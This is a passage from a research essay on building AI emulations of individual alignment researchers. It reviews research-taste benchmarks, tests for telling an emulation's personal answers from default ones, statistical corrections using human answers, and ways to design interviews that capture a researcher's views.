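Here the convergence did no visible harm. Teams with less varied ideas scored as well as the others, and when Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition was run only once, but the result is what we would expect from Rosenstock and colleagues' criticism of Zollman, because fast, fairly clear feedback makes learning easy.

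Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting every proposal that an AI judge didn't find surprising enough. The winning methods' surprise ratings rose to 64 and 66, and these methods scored as well as or better than those from the ordinary runs. In a separate behavioural audit, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was worse and barely improved on the untrained model. So a lab can get novel ideas by filtering, without emulating anyone, but it needs another way to judge which of them to believe. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks for that on these tasks.

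Models have also become good at choosing experiments when someone else supplies the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. To reach the same scores, the best expert attempts used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost roughly 30 times as much. Sherburn also counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

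### Judging ideas before anyone can test them

Much alignment research has no score to improve, so researchers must decide which ideas are worth trying before any results exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this. Ten safety researchers rated AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model must pick which proposal in each pair a particular researcher rated higher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those 18 included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

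An emulation with no view of its own on a proposal may not have the field's view to fall back on either, which complicates the claim that emulations revert to consensus. The benchmark leaves out most disputed cases, because it keeps only choices a researcher made with strong confidence and by a clear margin. On 63 of the 92 pairs, the other researchers' ratings mostly pointed the same way. Fable 5 chose correctly on 64% of those, so even the best model only partly captured what the experts agreed on.

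Baig and colleagues found that models judged proposals partly by how well they answered their motivating questions, even though the instructions said not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well they did so. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. The habit looks like the Assistant's, since post-training rewards a chatbot for answering what the user asked.

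Information about individual researchers helped some models and not others. When the prompt included examples of earlier ratings, the models often applied crude rules based on, for example, which training techniques a researcher seemed to like. The emulations in Gu and colleagues' benchmark similarly borrowed methods from a researcher's old papers without the thinking behind them.

The human researchers also had little consensus to begin with. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Misread proposals caused 17% of the disagreements, but 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize, and another 21% from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Emulations that lack their originals' expectations and priorities would lose these disagreements as well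 as the ones caused by misreading.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader of the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had done enough work to form a considered opinion. Agreement with ten researchers also measures popularity, and a proposal that most of them disliked might still have been the right one to fund.

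### The tasks that suffer most

The loss matters least when people agree on how to measure progress and trying an idea takes little time and few resources. Emulations with completely conventional views could do this work, but so could agents that imitate nobody. The loss also matters little for carrying out a project that is already specified, or for exploring a list of known approaches, because the lab can assign emulations to the unpopular ones.

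Reverting to consensus matters more when a lab has too few ideas to test. An emulation of a researcher with unusual views should suggest ideas that other emulations would not, but it often won't on topics the researcher's data doesn't cover. A novelty filter can partly make up for this if the lab can test many bad ideas. If each test takes a year, the lab needs the original researcher's judgment about which unusual idea to try.

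Research probably loses most in choosing problems and deciding what counts as progress. Chen and colleagues had one team improve a model's results on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team had never seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The researchers noticed because they had other benchmarks, but a new problem may have only one, or none. If a hundred emulations inherit the field's confidence in a bad measure, they will all work quickly toward the wrong target. Our sceptic might have objected to the measure, but her emulation is more likely to accept it unless the flaw involves inspecting networks.

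## Telling a personal answer from a default answer

A lab could guard against these losses if it knew which of an emulation's answers depend on the original researcher's corpus. This is rarely clear from the answer alone, but an operator can test it by changing the model's input and checking whether the answer changes.

### Four runs of the same question

The operator asks the same model the same question in four ways: with the researcher's full corpus, with no personal data, with a two-sentence biography, and with another researcher's corpus. In the no-data run, the operator still asks for an alignment researcher's view but leaves out her name, because pre-training may have included a well-known researcher's work. The operator needs to repeat each run because, if single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, two averages of 20 answers can differ by 6 points through chance alone.

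The invented scores below run from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), and show four patterns that might appear for our sceptic.

| Proposal | Full corpus | No personal data | Biography only | Another researcher's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs should publish dangerous findings | 41 | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Governments should license AI developers | 19 | 60 | 17 | 55 |
| Companies should share their models' weights | 32 | 55 | 53 | 34 |
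| Outside auditors should be able to stop a training run | 88 | 50 | 35 | 52 |

On publishing, her corpus doesn't change the answer, so the answer is a default, though she may happen to agree with it. On licensing, the biography alone produces nearly the same answer as four hundred pages of her work, which suggests the model is drawing on the stereotype of a sceptic. On sharing weights, another researcher's papers have the same effect as hers, so the model is probably giving a view common in the field's writing. The answer on auditors is the only one that depends on something specific to her corpus.

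These four runs can miss a view borrowed from a famous figure. If her vocabulary leads the model to give the opinion of the best-known critic of inspection, that opinion will appear only in the full-corpus run and will look like a personal answer. Prompting the model for the critic's view in a fifth run would expose the borrowing.

Because research proposals have no score to compare, the operator can list the main choices in each one, such as the method, the measure of success and the approaches it rejects, and have people compare these lists without knowing which run produced each proposal. Using an AI judge for this is risky because the judges Balepur and colleagues tested could not predict which descriptions researchers would reject.

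### Choosing the other researcher

If the operator picks the other researcher at random, as Gu and colleagues did, both the author and the topic change. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can distort a comparison. Its model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six items from a user's history.

| History the model received | Accuracy |
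|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A patchwork of other users' articles, matched on category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| None (a model trained without histories) | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

A user's own history beats the random swap by 10.1 percentage points. This gap overstates the value of that history because an irrelevant history does harm, and a model that never had a history beats the random swap by 7.9 points. The user's own history beats the matched patchwork by only 0.9 points. For users who were not in the training data, its advantage over a similar user's history was too small to distinguish from zero.

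An operator should therefore choose papers on the same subjects as the original researcher's, whatever positions they take. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a system that selects personal records for a prompt. The system matches other people's records by subject, length and relevance to the question, and ignores what those people did. It credits a record as personal only if the record helps more than its matches do and the whole selection works better than no records at all.

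Romanova and colleagues also found that hiding the history only at test time made the history look about twice as valuable, at 4.8 points instead of 2.3, because the model had learned to rely on it. If an emulation is fine-tuned, the no-data run should therefore use the model from before fine-tuning.

### Why a distinctive answer can still be wrong

The score of 88 on auditors shows that her corpus influenced the answer, but she might still disagree with it. She wants someone outside the companies to hold developers to account, but she may mean courts and consider auditors easy to capture. The model may also have relied on an irrelevant detail, as Qwen 3 did with a researcher's old dataset. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the full survey record changed the twins' answers considerably but barely improved their accuracy.

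### Removing a topic she did write about

The operator can check whether personal-looking answers are accurate by asking questions that the original researcher answered in her own writing. The operator picks a topic on which the researcher took a clear position, deletes every passage that bears on it (including interviews, summaries and replies to critics), asks the emulation about it and compares the answer with what the researcher wrote. The operator then restores the passages and repeats the test with another topic.

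The model must not have learned the researcher's position in training. If it can state her view when given only her name, the test measures what it memorized. Testing on topics she first wrote about after the model's training data ends avoids this problem.

Since raw accuracy mostly rewards repeating the field's view, a better score compares the emulation's errors with those of someone who always gives that view:

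score = 1 − [sum of (her view − emulation's answer)²] / [sum of (her view − field's view)²].

The denominator is the sum of her squared deviations from the field. A perfect emulation scores 1, one that repeats the field's view scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Here are six invented results for our sceptic.

| Removed topic | Field's view | Her view | Emulation's answer |
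|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could be catastrophic | 85 | 90 | 83 |
| Labs should publish their safety tests | 80 | 78 | 84 |
| Today's safety methods are good enough | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Inspecting networks will catch deceptive AI | 60 | 20 | 61 |
| Larger models will be easier to align | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| Companies can be trusted to test their own models | 35 | 20 | 32 |

The emulation is off by 11.8 points on average, so its accuracy is 88.2%. Giving the field's view on every question would have achieved 88.5%. The emulation's score on deviations is −0.02, which means it has captured nothing that distinguishes her from the field. If a second emulation answered 45 on inspection and 28 on trusting companies, and gave the field's view on everything else, its accuracy would be only four percentage points higher, at 92.2%, but its score on deviations would be 0.60.

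One topic, inspection, accounts for 85% of the denominator in this example, so a real check needs dozens of topics, or results pooled across several researchers. Even an ideal emulation would score below 1, because some shrinkage toward the field's view is justified and the researcher's own answers would vary if someone asked her twice. The field's view should come from a survey where one exists, since published papers overrepresent the people who write most.

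The check is also easier than the real task. Researchers often return to related subjects, so deleting one topic leaves its neighbours in the corpus, while a silent topic may have none. The missing neighbours could matter a great deal. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, showing the model a user's history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the history contained the new article's category, but lowered it by 0.7 points when it didn't. An operator can measure how the score declines by deleting the nearest related topics as well, then the next nearest, and recording the score each time. A silent topic should score about the same as removed topics equally far from the remaining text.

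Removed topics also show how far to trust each pattern from the four runs. Suppose that on 30 removed topics, only her corpus produced the emulation's answer, and that in 21 of those 30 the answer was closer to her real position than the field's view was. A similar pattern on a silent topic would then deserve moderate trust, about 70%, or somewhat less if the topic is far from anything she wrote.

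### Labelling, abstaining and giving a range

The easiest way to handle a default answer is to label it. The emulation's answer on publishing could carry a note that the model gives the same answer without her papers. A reader can still use the answer, and it may well be right, since most consensus views are. When emulations pass conclusions to one another, a program has to pass on the labels too. Otherwise, the same default repeated by a hundred emulations will look like independent agreement.

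Abstaining is safer when someone will act on the answer because it is the researcher's own. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent evaluations find that models are still bad at deciding when to abstain across many kinds of unanswerable question, and that fine-tuning can make them worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that describing in the prompt when to abstain helped, without greatly reducing how many questions the models answered when they should. But most unanswerable questions have no answer for anyone, whereas a topic missing from a researcher's data usually has a good generic answer, which makes the gap harder to notice. In *iPrefBench* (2026), seven leading AI agents carried out 130 incomplete requests on a phone, and they had the most difficulty recognizing which information about the user was missing and had to come from the user.

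In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) located the failure more precisely by testing eight models in conversations where a user's preference was settled, uncertain or revised. When the preference was settled, the models correctly acted on it 83% of the time. When it was uncertain, they should have asked, checked or hedged, but did so only 37% of the time. Yet they picked a suitable reply from a list in 82% of the uncertain cases, and when told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. Explaining the strategies in the prompt did not reliably help, but targeted training helped somewhat.

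So it seems better to use the operator's comparison to decide whether an answer is a default, and if it is, to have a program tell the emulation to abstain or hedge. The emulation's own confidence is a weak substitute. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model predicted real users' next "like" with 54% accuracy, and gave its choice an average probability of 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong. An emulated researcher also always answers as an expert, and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that three older models expressed more confidence when they answered as experts, with about the same accuracy.

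A third response is to give a range. In the earlier licensing example, the best estimate of our sceptic's view was 28.7 with a standard deviation of 19.1, so there is about a two-thirds chance that her view lies between 10 and 48. A range is more useful when it comes with the facts that would narrow it. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find such facts, for example whether someone is sensitive to price, for 300 choices that characters face in television comedies. The models could do this to a useful degree, although human annotators agreed on only 59% of the facts. An emulation of the sceptic might report that her view on licensing depends on whether she trusts regulators, which her papers never mention.

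### More variety, no more information

Sampling many answers and keeping one for each emulation restores a group's diversity, but the added variation is unrelated to the person. It raises the typical error for our sceptic from 19.1 points to 27.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulates readers who answer questions about science news. Real readers were right 35% of the time, wrong 41% and unsure 24%. A model asked directly was right 92% of the time and never unsure, and giving it personas hardly changed this. The researchers then limited what the simulated readers could remember, added an "I don't know" option and had the model state a probability for each answer before sampling. With these changes, the simulated readers were right 38% of the time, wrong 31% and unsure 31%. This is close to the human distribution, which is what the simulation needed. But the overall percentages would be the same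 if the simulated readers swapped answers, so they cannot show that any one of them resembles a particular person.

Drawing more samples from the model doesn't help either. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) likens a model to a hidden pool of human respondents whose size is fixed by how closely the model's answers match people's. A thousand samples may therefore contain no more information about the public than a few dozen interviews.

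### Correcting the model with human answers

A few real answers can correct some errors. Suppose a lab has emulated 200 researchers, whose answers on licensing average 52. It asks 20 of the originals, and they turn out to be 11 points less supportive than their emulations on average. The corrected estimate for the whole group is 41. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining model predictions with human data, generalizes this:

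estimate = λ × (average emulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ × emulated answer),

where the second average covers only the people who answered in person. The weight λ is 1 in the example, and it should be lower when the emulations track individuals poorly. At best, the method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r² / (1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between real and emulated answers, n is the number of people asked and N is the number of additional emulations.

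*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* applied this to 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. The highest correlation was 0.26, which would help at most as much as recruiting 7% more people. Replacing a tenth of a study's participants would require a correlation above 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), so the twins could not do this in any of the 12 experiments.

They were easier to correct on average. In a separate study of how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility, GPT-5.4's estimates were 26 points from the human results. Correcting them with 25 human answers reduced the gap to 15 points, and using 500 reduced it to 4. But the combined estimates were often less precise than the human answers alone. Human answers can remove an error that the model's predictions share, but they can't supply the information about individuals that those predictions lack.

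Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, tried to correct predictions for individuals. They trained a small network on about 133,000 human answers from Twin-2K-500, and gave it the question, the person's demographics and the answers of eight language models. Accuracy rose from 76.4% with GPT-4o alone to 84.5% with the network. But a version without the language models' answers reached 81.8%, and the correlation across people answering the same question rose only from 0.285 to 0.298, so most of the improvement must have come from better predictions of the typical answer. The questions also weren't silent topics in the field's sense, because the training data included other people's answers to them.

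The simplest way to correct an emulation of one researcher is to ask the real researcher 20 questions and compare her answers with the emulation's. If the emulation is, say, 8 points too agreeable on average, the correction subtracts 8 points from all its answers. This corrects only the person signal, meaning her general tendency to agree. Her view on licensing remains as uncertain as before unless licensing was one of the 20 questions.

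### What caution costs

Asking the original researcher about licensing settles the matter if she is alive and willing. A commenter on johnswentworth's post about simulated researchers suggested that the AI could occasionally query the real researcher to check its predictions. The difficulty is how often it would need to ask. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a digital twin answered survey questions when its confidence exceeded 75% and referred the rest, 48.9% of them, to the person it modeled. On the questions it answered, it was off by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, though its confidence may have been high partly because nearly everyone answers those questions the same way.

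A researcher who makes 20 judgement calls a week could answer half of them again. An emulation working a hundred times faster would make 2,000 a week and, at the same rate, send her about 1,000 questions, which would take her about 80 hours at five minutes each. The lab must choose which questions to ask her. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) predicts which new survey questions most need human answers from how much models' answers differed from people's on past questions. A lab could make similar predictions from its removed-topic results, and give priority to questions on which many later decisions depend. It could ask some of these questions in planned interviews before the emulation starts work.

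The comparison takes a lot of compute. The lab has to generate 80 answers (four runs, each repeated 20 times) for every one it uses, and the model has to read an entire corpus for half of them. This is practical for choosing a research direction but not for every small decision.

A worse problem with abstention is that the lab loses the answers it most wants. An emulation of our sceptic that abstains on every topic her data doesn't cover will still answer questions about inspection, which the lab could answer by reading her papers, but not about licensing. It would rarely misrepresent her, so its record would look excellent. Any report of an emulation's accuracy should therefore include the share of questions it answered, with new problems counted separately.

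The lab can avoid some of this loss by not attributing default answers to the researcher. When the comparison shows that an answer is a default, the model can still design a licensing scheme and argue for it as its own proposal. It can add the points her papers support, such as her objection to relying on inspection, and leave the rest for her or someone else to judge.

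## Interviewing the researcher before building the emulation

If the original researcher is alive and willing, a builder can close some of the gaps by interviewing her before the emulation starts work. Even a day of interviews, which adds little text to four hundred pages of papers, can help because the builder chooses the subjects and can ask about those she never happened to publish on.

### A thousand two-hour interviews

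In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, with topics ranging from the person's life story to their views on policing, and made up follow-up questions as it went. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered surveys as that person.

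The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey. When participants answered them again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their answers, while the simulations matched 69%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 85%, the study's best-known figure. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and drops 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. The last column of the table, which isn't in the paper, rescales accuracy so that always giving the most common answer scores 0% and predicting people's answers as accurately as they repeat them scores 100%.

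| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 39% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 47% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

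The 85% overstates how much of a person an interview captures, because generic answers also score high here, as Ahn and colleagues found with other surveys. In the revised data, always giving the most common answer reaches 75% of people's consistency with themselves, and using the interview raises this to 87%. The interview therefore closes about half of the gap between knowing nothing about the individual and knowing how they answered the same question before.

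Half is still far more than Peng and colleagues' twins gained from nearly 500 survey answers. In a smaller comparison of 200 participants, simulations based on demographics matched the real person 61% of the time and a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%. They also became less stereotyped, as the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. This is the best evidence so far that the right personal data can move a model away from its default.

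The data was right partly because the interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Shortening the transcripts did surprisingly little harm. In the 2024 version, removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered the headline figure from 85% to 79%, and replacing it with a bullet-point summary lowered the figure to 83%. This doesn't mean that 24 minutes with a researcher are enough. A random fifth of a two-hour transcript still contains something from most parts of the conversation, but a 24-minute interview would have to leave out most subjects.

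The two versions give different results on whether interviews beat questionnaires. In the 2024 version, simulations built from survey and game answers scored 76%, well below those built from interviews. In the revision, the two kinds of data tied. The newer model may explain part of this, but the rules for withholding data also changed. The first version withheld every answer in the same category as the question, while the revision withheld only the answers to the questions being asked, so the model could use answers to closely related ones. In the revision, interviews better predicted people's work, religion and well-being, and surveys better predicted their attitudes. A list of direct questions may therefore capture a researcher's opinions at least as well as a conversation about her life.

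Interviews did not make the simulations more accurate in games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices were off by 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone would also have been off by 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suspect that people describe their values in interviews without revealing how they act on them when the incentives change. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) draws a similar conclusion in its subtitle, that interviews elicit traits rather than decision policies.

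In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed knowledge workers about how they work, then asked simulations of them to judge ideas for new AI products. Across the group, the simulated reactions had roughly the right distribution, but individual simulations did not match the people they were based on. Judging a new idea professionally is closer to what an emulated researcher would do than stating one's religion in a survey, so this result should make us less optimistic than Park and colleagues' figures alone would.

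### Broad and narrow questions

Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth its cost if the task concerned exercise. The shrinkage formulas can put a number on this. Suppose again that researchers' views on each topic have a standard deviation τ of 20 points, and that a single answer has an error σ of 10. If a question correlates ρ with a problem the emulation will face, her answer reduces the variance of the estimate for that problem by

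ρ² × τ² × τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 320ρ².

A broad question, such as how far she trusts companies to check themselves, might correlate 0.3 with each of five problems. It would then remove 28.8 units of variance from each, or 144 in total. A narrow question that correlates 0.8 with a single problem removes 205 units, and asking about that problem directly removes all 320.

The formula squares the correlation, so a question weakly linked to many problems is worth less than it seems. The broad question would need to be linked to eight problems to beat the narrow one. Broad questions also overlap with each other. If five of them correlate 0.3 with one another and with the five problems, together they remove 367 of the 2,000 units of variance, while five narrow questions, one for each problem, remove at least 1,024.

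Broad questions become more useful than narrow ones when the lab doesn't know which problems will come up. Suppose there are fifty possible problems, each with a 10% chance of arising. A narrow question about one of them now removes only 20 units on average, because that problem will probably never arise. A broad question that correlates 0.3 with all fifty still removes 144. A builder should therefore ask narrow questions about the problems already on the lab's schedule and some broad ones to prepare for later problems.

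Disagreement among experts matters even more. If the field nearly agrees, with a τ of 5 instead of 20, asking her about the problem directly removes only 5 units instead of 320, because the default is already close to her view.

A survey of alignment researchers could supply the correlations between opinions on the topics it covers. Asking a language model to guess them is risky because models exaggerate how well one opinion predicts another, which would make broad questions look more useful than they are. For example, if a model guesses that scepticism about inspection fully predicts a person's view on licensing, there would seem to be no reason to ask about licensing.

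In this simple model, a question removes the same amount of variance whatever the answer is, so the builder could write the whole list of questions in advance. Adapting the interview helps only when one answer changes which question is worth asking next. For instance, if the researcher opposes any licensing of AI, the builder has no reason to ask her who should grant the licences.

A more general measure covers such cases. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1. The expected information gain of a question is

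H(target answers | answers so far) − expected H(target answers | answers so far and the new answer).

A good interview question has an answer that is uncertain and bears on the problems the emulation will face. Suppose the emulation gives a 50% chance that the researcher supports licences, and her answer to some question would move this to either 90% or 10%. Her answer would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. Her favourite programming language may be just as hard to predict, but knowing it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about licences.

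### What one direct answer recovers

Real people answer less consistently than the example assumes, but in Ahn and colleagues' analysis, one earlier answer to the same question still recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, while the digital twins recovered a tenth. So for the questions that matter most, spending a minute asking the researcher is more useful than having a very long record about something else.

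The 58% nearly matches the shrinkage weight. With 54.8 points of this signal and 38.8 points of noise, one answer should recover 54.8 / (54.8 + 38.8), or 59%. If the noise on each occasion is independent, two answers would recover 74% and three 81%. Asking a second time therefore adds about 15 points, while a first question about another equally important topic adds nearly 60. The builder should spend most of the time on new questions and repeat only a few, mainly to learn how consistent this researcher's answers are.

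### Tested ways to choose the next question

In an early experiment, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) simply told GPT-4 to ask people good questions (*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*). It questioned them for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Another copy of GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases. Across 388 participants, the predictions were better after questioning than after people wrote their own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant, but most people found answering questions no harder than writing, and often easier.

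The experiment also showed that people misstate their own rules. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. Similarly, a researcher who says she would never trust an auditor paid by the company might approve a particular scheme in which the company pays the auditor.

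Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, chose questions by expected information gain. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on many people's answers so that it learned how answers to different questions correlate. For a new person, the model simulated the possible answers to each of 20 candidate questions and estimated how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty about five target questions. It asked the question with the largest expected reduction, added the person's real answer, and repeated the process.

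On a survey of political opinions, this system predicted about 60% of the target answers after asking four questions. The same model without training, asking random questions, predicted 41%. A version trained differently, which asked the questions worded most like the targets, predicted 50%. These comparisons mix the effects of better training and better questions, so Wang and colleagues also compared chosen questions with random ones using the same trained model, and the chosen questions always led to better predictions.

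Choosing questions helped most with unusual people. When the target was an answer that fewer than 30% of people would give, the relative improvement in accuracy was five times as large as for targets in general. In mathematics tutoring and Twenty Questions, it was more than ten times as large. This is encouraging for emulating researchers with heterodox views, because random questions rarely touch the few subjects on which they differ from everyone else.

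But the method only works if the model can already predict how answers relate. In Twenty Questions, when an untrained model chose questions by its own estimates of information gain, accuracy on the hardest targets was almost 15% lower than with random questions. Wang and colleagues' theory suggests this happens because the system plans its questions in a simulated world. If that world differs too much from reality, planning better within it can make the real result worse. Current models may be better calibrated, but a lab should still check a model's choice of questions against real answers from several researchers.

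A greedy method chooses one question at a time without looking further ahead. If each extra question adds less information than the one before, this method gains at least 63% of what the best possible set of questions would, by the model's own estimates. Looking several questions ahead did better in all the tests but needed more computing.

Later work addresses which questions to ask and when to stop. *VISTA* (2026) chooses questions by how much they should reveal about the target answers, rather than about a person's values in general, and can stop at a different point for each person. Stopping is harder for models without such a rule. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), with patient simulated users, training a model to ask questions raised the utility it recovered on vague requests from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model could decide how many questions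 to ask, it stopped too early and missed useful information. An interviewer that has a whole afternoon with a researcher should probably ask a fixed number of questions.

The builder must also decide which interview answers to put in the prompt for a given problem. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to choose personal details for each survey question and reviews earlier evidence that relevance matters more than quantity. In one study it cites, by Hwang and colleagues, the three past opinions most similar to the target question worked as well as a profile with demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions. In another, irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with objective answers. Fröhling and colleagues expect personal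 details to help most on questions that divide people, and to do harm where nearly everyone agrees and the model's default answer is already right.

### Gwern's proposal to train an interviewer

All of these methods either choose from existing questions or use whatever questions a chatbot generates. In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, Gwern proposes training a model to write good questions. He doubts that prompting a chatbot is enough, because it might just imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst. Ordinary personality tests also waste time, because they ask everyone the same questions, even when a model could already predict the answers.

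His first step is to train a model on a large collection of personality tests, in which each record contains a question, an answer and a number that identifies the respondent. A few people who took every test would be more useful than thousands who took one each. The trained model can estimate which respondent gave a set of answers.

That estimate can be used to score interviews. With 1,000 respondents, the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.1%. If one person in ten gives a particular answer, that answer raises the true respondent's probability to 1%. A program searches each person's answers for the question that raises this probability most, then for the best second question, and so on, until it has a very short interview that identifies the person. Gwern proposes generating many such interviews and training the model on them, so that it learns to ask strangers similarly revealing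 questions.

The model would still have been trained only on the questions in the tests. To get beyond them, Gwern suggests having it invent perhaps 10,000 people, each starting from a made-up interview, and asking them anything. The program would then search their answers for the shortest revealing interviews, this time without repeating a question. A model trained on these would have to learn to come up with new questions.

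Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal, and its score can reward questions that identify a person without helping to predict her views. The street where she grew up might be enough to identify her among 1,000 respondents, and the model could then recall all her other answers. For someone outside that group, the model has no answers to recall, and her street reveals little about how she would judge a research proposal. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring questions on how well they predict a person's other answers.

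A second problem is that the model tends to make the invented people's opinions too consistent. The interviewer would learn to infer the rest of someone's views from a few questions about their camp, and would be least prepared for researchers with unusual combinations of views. Mixing in answers from real researchers would help, though there may be too few of them to correct every false association.

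Gwern doubts that the method extends to abilities such as science and mathematics. Personality tests have a respondent to identify, and he can't see what the equivalent would be in proving theorems or designing proteins. So an interview could reveal which proofs a researcher finds convincing or which projects she would abandon, but it would not give the model her skill at finding proofs. In alignment research, choosing problems and judging weak evidence depend on both taste and ability, so an interview would capture these judgements only in part.

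Gwern already uses a simpler version and is satisfied with it. He has a chatbot study one of his essays or interviews, brainstorm questions, write several answers he might give to each, and ask him the most interesting question. He says the questions expose weak spots and subjects on which his answers are hard to predict, and that he often needs a break after answering. He reports no measurements, and an unpredictable answer may be irrelevant to every problem the emulation will face. To keep the questions relevant, the builder could list those problems in the prompt and have the model explain how each possible answer would change its prediction for one of them.

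### A plan for one researcher

Suppose a lab wants to emulate our sceptic for a two-year project on testing AI systems before release. It should start by listing perhaps forty decisions the project is likely to require, such as which failures to test for, when to abandon a test, and who should see the results. The list should include small decisions if they come up often, because many later choices may depend on them.

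Next, the lab asks some of her colleagues for their views on each decision. If they agree, it can keep the default unless her papers give some reason to expect her to disagree. For the remaining decisions, it compares the emulation's answers with and without her corpus, and prioritizes the decisions where the corpus makes no difference or repeated answers vary widely.

The interviewer should then present specific cases and ask for a verdict on each before asking for principles. For example, the interviewer could ask whether a company should be free to release a model that has passed an outside audit when the company is the auditor's largest client. If the researcher says no, the interviewer changes one detail at a time, so that the government pays the auditor instead, or a court can fine the auditor for missing a danger. In her papers, she says only that somebody outside the companies must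 hold developers to account. Her answers would show whether she distrusts auditors in general or only those with a reason to please the company.

The interviewer can also use cases to find a threshold quickly. To learn how likely a catastrophe must be before the researcher would stop a training run, the interviewer can start at 50% and halve the remaining range after each answer. Seven answers narrow it to less than 1 percentage point if she is consistent. She won't be that precise in practice, and the point where she begins to hesitate is worth recording too.

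Her reasons matter at least as much as her verdicts. A verdict on auditors covers only auditors, but if her reason is that anyone paid to find nothing will find nothing, it also applies to internal safety teams, benchmarks and published evaluations. The interviewer should ask what would change her mind and where her principle stops applying. Otherwise the model may apply it too broadly and produce an emulation more consistent than she is.

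She should spend some of the time working while thinking aloud. The lab could give her several research proposals or puzzling results she hasn't seen and record what she checks first, what bores her and when she gives up, details that rarely appear in papers. Thinking aloud also provides evidence of what she does, which is valuable because the interviews in Park and colleagues' study revealed little about behaviour in games.

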